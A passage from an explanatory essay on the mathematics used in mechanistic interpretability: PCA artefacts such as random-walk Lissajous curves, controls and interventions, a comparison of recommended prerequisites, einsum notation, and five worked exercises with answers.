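PCA can produce smooth curves from data with no interesting shape. Suppose a point takes n random steps in a space with far more than n dimensions. The steps are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of the positions at times s and t is roughly proportional to the smaller of s and t, whichever steps occurred. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that after centring, the variance along component k is proportional to

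1 / (2(1 − cos(πk/n))) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the total variance. The first three explain 61, 15 and 7 percent. The participation ratio of these shares is 2.5, however many dimensions the walk has.

The position along component k follows cos(πkt/n). Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that two oscillations at different frequencies trace. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second component plotted against the first is a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the curves with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and a finite covariance whose rank is much larger than the number of steps. Activations over a few hundred tokens, or weights during training, could easily meet these conditions.

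Ordered data produce similar curves if similarity falls steadily with distance along the list. The first principal component tends to run from one end of the list to the other, and the second separates the middle from both ends, so a plot of the two looks like a horseshoe. If the ends of the list are also similar, as with December and January, the curve closes into a circle. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses related oscillations that PCA produces from smooth or shifted signals. It also shows a normal distribution, a set of clusters and a drawing of a dinosaur that all have the same principal components.

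Small differences in timing can add dimensions too. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all record one signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ:

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The signal has one dimension, but PCA finds a second component that follows its rate of change, z′(t).

### Controls for a suspicious curve

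Shuffling the order of the data is too weak a control, because it destroys the similarity between neighbours as well as the curve. A better control starts with random vectors and smooths them along the list until neighbours are as similar as in the real data. If a plot of these vectors shows the same curve, the original plot is evidence only of that similarity. Distances in the full space can also help distinguish a smooth curve from a random walk. Doubling a small separation between points in the list doubles the distance between them if they lie on a smooth curve, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 if they come from a random walk.

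These checks can't show whether the model uses the shape. The average activations for the 150 character counts would probably form a rippled curve in any model that gave nearby counts similar vectors. The stronger evidence is that changing the count within the subspace changed the line breaks as predicted.

Gupta and colleagues' test of time of day shows how to design such an intervention. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A random move of the same length, perpendicular to the ring, changed it by less than 0.03 hours. They also made a move of that length along the late-minus-early difference, after removing the part of that difference that lay in the weekday plane. Moving towards late changed the predicted hour by 1.1 hours,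 and moving towards early changed it by 1.8 hours. This last comparison matters most because it shows that the experiment could have detected an effect along the ring.

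## What newcomers are told to learn and what goes unused

Most of the methods described so far need only undergraduate linear algebra and some probability. Published advice for newcomers consistently puts linear algebra first but differs on which parts matter most. Nobody seems to have surveyed interpretability researchers about the mathematics they use, so the advice rests on the experience of a few researchers and course organisers.

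### Published advice

In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith list four core ideas from linear algebra: a basis, a change of basis, a matrix as a linear map, and a vector space as a geometric object that need not come with a preferred basis. They list SVD, eigenvalues, and how changing to an orthonormal basis differs from any other change of basis as useful extras. They also ask for probability up to the central limit theorem, and enough calculus to see that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes a network's gradients, is the chain rule. They wrote the guide partly to reassure newcomers, who they think greatly overestimate the skills required.

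Neel Nanda's later guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Nanda calls linear algebra "King" and says newcomers should understand why SVD works, what changing basis means and how low-rank matrices differ from full-rank ones. He also recommends basic probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus, and advises against learning other mathematics except for fun.

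SVD therefore went from an optional topic to an essential one. In *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, Callum McDougall, who wrote many of the field's coding tutorials, gives three reasons to learn it: transformers contain large matrices of low rank, their singular directions are often interpretable, and SVD helps with thinking about matrices in general. The first reason is the strongest, because an attention head's matrices have low rank by design, whereas singular directions are more interpretable in some models and types of matrix than in others. For the third, McDougall points out that SVD makes least-squares problems easy and gives PCA as a by-product. His proof of the decomposition uses only basic calculus, so a newcomer could learn SVD before eigenvalues, although courses usually teach eigenvalues first.

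ARENA, a London bootcamp for AI safety engineers, asks applicants for good Python and some knowledge of linear algebra, calculus and probability. Its planned preparatory reading and exercises for the course from 5 October to 6 November 2026 cover PyTorch (a programming library for neural networks), einops (a library for rearranging arrays) and some linear algebra. ARENA allotted about eight hours for this preparation, which is enough to review the material but not to learn it for the first time.

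HDU CS Wiki's *核心概念 / 知识* ("core concepts / knowledge"), a Chinese adaptation of ARENA's material, has a more detailed list. It requires rank, trace, determinant and transpose, and says SVD and eigenvalues are important but students don't need to master them. The trace is the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries, and the determinant is the factor by which the matrix multiplies volumes, with a minus sign if it also reflects them.

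| Topic | Nanda and Smith | Nanda (2025) | HDU CS Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of basis | Core | Essential | Required |
| Rank | Not listed | Essential | Required |
| SVD | Extra | Essential | Optional |
| Eigenvalues | Extra | Not listed | Optional |
| Trace and determinant | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

One of the wiki's own questions is a reason to give SVD higher priority. It is about the rank of a product of two matrices, which can't exceed the rank of either factor. According to the answer, transformers often contain large matrices of low rank, which people analyse with tools such as SVD.

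The trace also belongs on the list. It equals the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the numerator of the copying score for attention heads. It is also used in the participation ratio, which is the squared trace of the covariance matrix divided by the trace of its square. The determinant has no comparable use. A head's 768 by 768 value-output matrix has a rank of at most 64, so its determinant is always zero.

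Advice also differs on how to study. Nanda and the wiki both recommend the 3Blue1Brown videos, which teach linear algebra through animated geometry. Illinois Wesleyan University's *Resources Linear Algebra*, a reading list for a deep learning course, makes them optional and calls them "less relevant to our uses". This is probably because someone building a network mostly needs to know which arrays can be multiplied together, while someone interpreting one has to reason about directions and subspaces.

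### The case for more mathematics

*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* argues that people may need a much more general theory of deep learning before they can rely on interpretability for safety. It also argues that the biggest difficulty will be making the methods work quickly and reliably on large models. At present, mathematicians mostly add rigour to what others have observed, and their work moves more slowly than engineering practice.

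The essay's main analogy is with algebraic topology, which assigns algebraic objects to shapes. Its founders had to work through tedious details, such as how to define the boundary of a triangle, but the resulting theory gives mathematicians general methods for studying shapes they have never seen. The other analogy is with physics, which uses a theory of continuous symmetries that pure mathematicians had developed largely for its own sake. According to the essay, this analogy may fail because a trained network may be less suited to mathematical description than nature is.

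Some organisations already recruit for theoretical work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that its research now runs into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes a mentoring programme with ARC's researchers and mentions empirical work for only a minority of projects. One of the mentors, Jacob Hilton, has a doctorate in set theory. MATS as a whole doesn't require machine learning experience, and many of its successful fellows come from mathematics or physics.

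These examples don't show that someone starting on experiments needs more mathematics. Topology and continuous symmetries appear in the essay only as analogies, so it gives no reason to study either first. Simple mathematics has also been enough for a good deal so far. The algebra of averages resolved much of the dispute about hierarchical concepts, and a short calculation with variances corrects the participation ratio for sample size. If the essay is right about large models, these tools may not be enough later.

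### A university syllabus compared with the methods

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Advanced Review of Basic Mathematics* (2026) is an aerospace course for students who have already taken linear algebra and calculus. It suits interpretability well because it treats a matrix as a representation of a linear map in particular bases. It also draws on Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, which Nanda, Smith and the Chinese wiki recommend. The second column of the table below comes from the syllabus, and the third and fourth are judgements based on the experiments described so far.

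| Topic | In the syllabus | Use in interpretability | How often needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases and linear maps | Yes | Comparing coordinates between layers, heads and models | Constantly |
| Dot products, norms and projections | Yes | Probing, steering, ablation, logit attribution | Constantly |
| Rank and singular values | Yes | Reading weights, PCA, aligning models | Often |
| Least squares | Yes | Linear probes and maps between models | Often |
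| Eigenvalues and eigenvectors | Yes | Covariance matrices, the copying test | Often |
| Multivariate derivatives | Yes | Effects of small changes to activations | Often |
| Fourier series | Yes | Networks that do arithmetic or count | Occasionally |
| Determinants | Not as a separate topic | Probability densities in theoretical work | Rarely |
| Characteristic and minimal polynomials | Yes | None of the experiments described | Almost never |
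| Jordan form | Yes | None of the experiments described | Almost never |
| Simplex method | Yes | None of the experiments described | Almost never |
| Row reduction by hand, Cramer's rule, cofactor expansion | No | None of the experiments described | Almost never |
| Concentration in high dimensions | No | Judging cosines, superposition | Constantly |
| Estimation from samples and null distributions | No | Probes, estimates of dimension, random baselines | Constantly |
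| Tensor notation | No | Code for almost any experiment | Constantly |

The topics in the row that begins with row reduction are usually taught in a first course. Row reduction solves a system of equations by adding multiples of one equation to another. Cramer's rule writes each unknown as a ratio of determinants, and cofactor expansion computes a determinant from smaller ones. Even a course aimed at machine learning, DeepLearning.AI's *Linear Algebra for Machine Learning and Data Science*, devotes two of its four weeks to systems of linear equations and one to determinants and eigenvectors.

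### Why some topics see little use

Cofactor expansion takes too long for large matrices. Computing an n by n determinant this way takes roughly n! multiplications, or about 10⁸⁹ for a 64 by 64 matrix, while row reduction takes fewer than 100,000 for the same matrix. Software therefore uses forms of row reduction, but researchers rarely have to do it themselves.

Exact methods such as row reduction can also miss that a matrix is close to one of lower rank. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4.0001) has rank 2 by row reduction, but its singular values are about 5 and 0.00002, so for most purposes it acts like a matrix of rank 1. Such matrices are common among trained weights. McDougall plots the singular values of a 1,024 by 768 transformer matrix that has rank 768 but is close to a matrix of much lower rank.

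The Jordan form is a nearly diagonal version of a matrix that doesn't have enough independent eigenvectors to form a basis. One such matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Changing its zero to 0.0001 gives it two independent eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1.01 and 0.99. Trained weights are very unlikely to match such a special case exactly. The Jordan form is more useful for linear differential equations, which the Illinois course also covers, because their solutions depend on applying the same matrix repeatedly. A standard transformer instead has different matrices in each layer, with non-linear steps between them.

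The eigenvalues of a matrix are the roots of its characteristic polynomial. Solving for these roots is convenient for a 2 by 2 matrix, but standard software uses other methods for large matrices because rounding errors in the polynomial's coefficients can change the roots a lot. Newcomers still benefit from understanding what an eigenvalue is.

### Exceptions

Fourier analysis was essential for understanding the waves in the network that adds numbers modulo 113, and similar waves appeared in the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. Someone who plans to study arithmetic or counting should learn Fourier analysis early.

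Representation theory extends the same idea to operations such as combining permutations, which *A Toy Model of Universality* studied in small networks. It assigns a matrix R(a) to each element a, so that R(a)R(b) is the matrix for the combination of a and b. A network can then score a candidate answer c with

trace of R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹

When c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace possible for a rotation matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are two-dimensional rotations, and a rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ. The trace of the product is therefore 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the cosine in the network's logits.

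Determinants matter in theoretical work with probability distributions. The formula for the density of a multivariate normal distribution includes division by the square root of the covariance matrix's determinant, so comparing how well two such distributions fit an activation requires both determinants. Even then, software usually works with the logarithms of the determinants. If 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates each have a variance of 0.25, the determinant is about 10^−2,466, which is too small for a computer to store in its usual number formats. Its natural logarithm is the sum of the natural logarithms of the eigenvalues, here about −5,678.

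### What the lists leave out

All the lists include basic probability, but none mentions null distributions or the near-orthogonality of random directions. The closest is a question in the Chinese wiki about the variance of a sum. The sum of two variables with the same variance has four times that variance if they are perfectly correlated, twice if they are independent, and zero if they are perfectly anticorrelated. The formula for interference between features uses the same reasoning.

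In his 2025 guide, Nanda tells newcomers to doubt exciting results and compare them with real baselines, but he presents this as a research habit, not as mathematics to learn. Beginners may therefore not know how to choose a baseline. In several of the disputes described earlier, the researchers knew enough linear algebra but disagreed about what random data would have produced. A newcomer who already knows projections and SVD would probably gain more from a week studying sampling and null distributions than from a second linear algebra course.

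In one of Nanda's suggested exercises, newcomers use the difference of means between 32 happy and 32 sad prompts to steer a model towards happier answers. The exercise teaches steering well, but 32 examples of each kind leave a lot of noise in a vector with 768 coordinates. The last exercise below is to estimate how much.

### Tensor notation and einsum

In programming, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes. A vector has one axis and a matrix has two. Queries for several texts can need four axes, one each for the text, the token position, the head and the coordinate. Ordinary matrix notation has no good way to show which axes a calculation combines.

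Einsum, short for Einstein summation, names them explicitly. A matrix times a vector is

`row col, col -> row`

The computer multiplies entries whose names match and adds up the results over every name missing on the right, here `col`. The attention scores of all heads, before scaling, are

`query head coord, key head coord -> head query key`

For a single head with the query (1, 2) and the keys (3, 1) and (1, 3), this gives the scores 5 and 7. Because `head` appears on the right, the calculation keeps the heads separate.

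Nanda and Smith strongly recommend einsum and einops because they consider tensor manipulation the main source of mistakes in PyTorch. Many of these mistakes produce no error message. For example, if a matrix M has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (3, 4), but using the transpose by accident gives (3, 0). Both calculations run because M is square. PyTorch's einsum accepts only single letters as axis names, so the Chinese course uses the einops version, which allows whole words. Named axes make a transposed matrix easier to notice, but the code still runs if someone gives the wrong name to an axis of the right size.

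### Five exercises

In GPT-2 small, each head's value-output matrix has rank at most 64. What is the maximum rank of the sum of these matrices over a layer's 12 heads?

The sum can have a rank of 12 × 64 = 768, the full width of the model. If all 12 heads attend to the same token, together they can copy information from every dimension of its vector, although each head ignores at least 704 dimensions.

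**2. Change of basis.** An activation is (2, 1), a probe has weights (1, 1), and a steering vector is (1, 0). Someone multiplies the second coordinate of every activation by 10. How must the probe and the steering vector change to keep working as before? What happens to the cosine between them?

*Answer.* The activation becomes (2, 10), and the probe's weights must become (1, 0.1) to keep the score at 3. The steering vector transforms in the same way as the activation, which leaves it at (1, 0). Its dot product with the probe is still 1, but their cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.995, whereas a rotation would not have changed the cosine.

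**3. Singular values and eigenvalues.** A model has two tokens in its vocabulary. When an attention head in the model attends to a token, it changes the logits by the matching column of the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). What are the matrix's singular values and eigenvalues, and does the head copy the tokens it attends to?

*Answer.* The singular values are 3 and 0, and both eigenvalues are 0. Attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 3, so the head has a strong effect. But the head never raises the logit of the token it attends to, so it doesn't copy. Someone who looked only at the eigenvalues might conclude that the head does nothing.

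**4. Chance in high dimensions.** A researcher compares one fixed direction with 500 others in a residual stream of width 1,024 and finds that the highest cosine similarity is 0.1. Would this be surprising if the 500 directions were random and isotropic?

*Answer.* No. The standard deviation of each cosine is 1/√1,024 = 0.031, so 0.1 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. A single random direction would score that high about 0.07 percent of the time, but with 500 tries, the chance that at least one does is about 29 percent.

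**5. Noise in a steering vector.** Nanda's exercise uses 32 happy and 32 sad prompts. Suppose that the 768 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1 among prompts of the same kind, and that the true difference between the means has length 10. How closely does the measured difference align with the true one? How could a researcher check this without knowing the true direction?

*Answer.* Each mean has a variance of 1/32 per coordinate, so the squared length of the noise in the difference is about 768 × 2/32 = 48. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so the measured difference has a length of about √(100 + 48) = 12.2 and a cosine with the true direction of about 10/12.2 = 0.82. With 128 prompts of each kind, the cosine would be about 0.94.

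To check, the researcher can split the prompts into two halves, each with 16 happy and 16 sad prompts, and compute a vector from each half. The squared noise in each vector is now about 96, so the expected cosine between them is about 100/196 = 0.51. If the true difference were zero, the expected cosine would be about 0.
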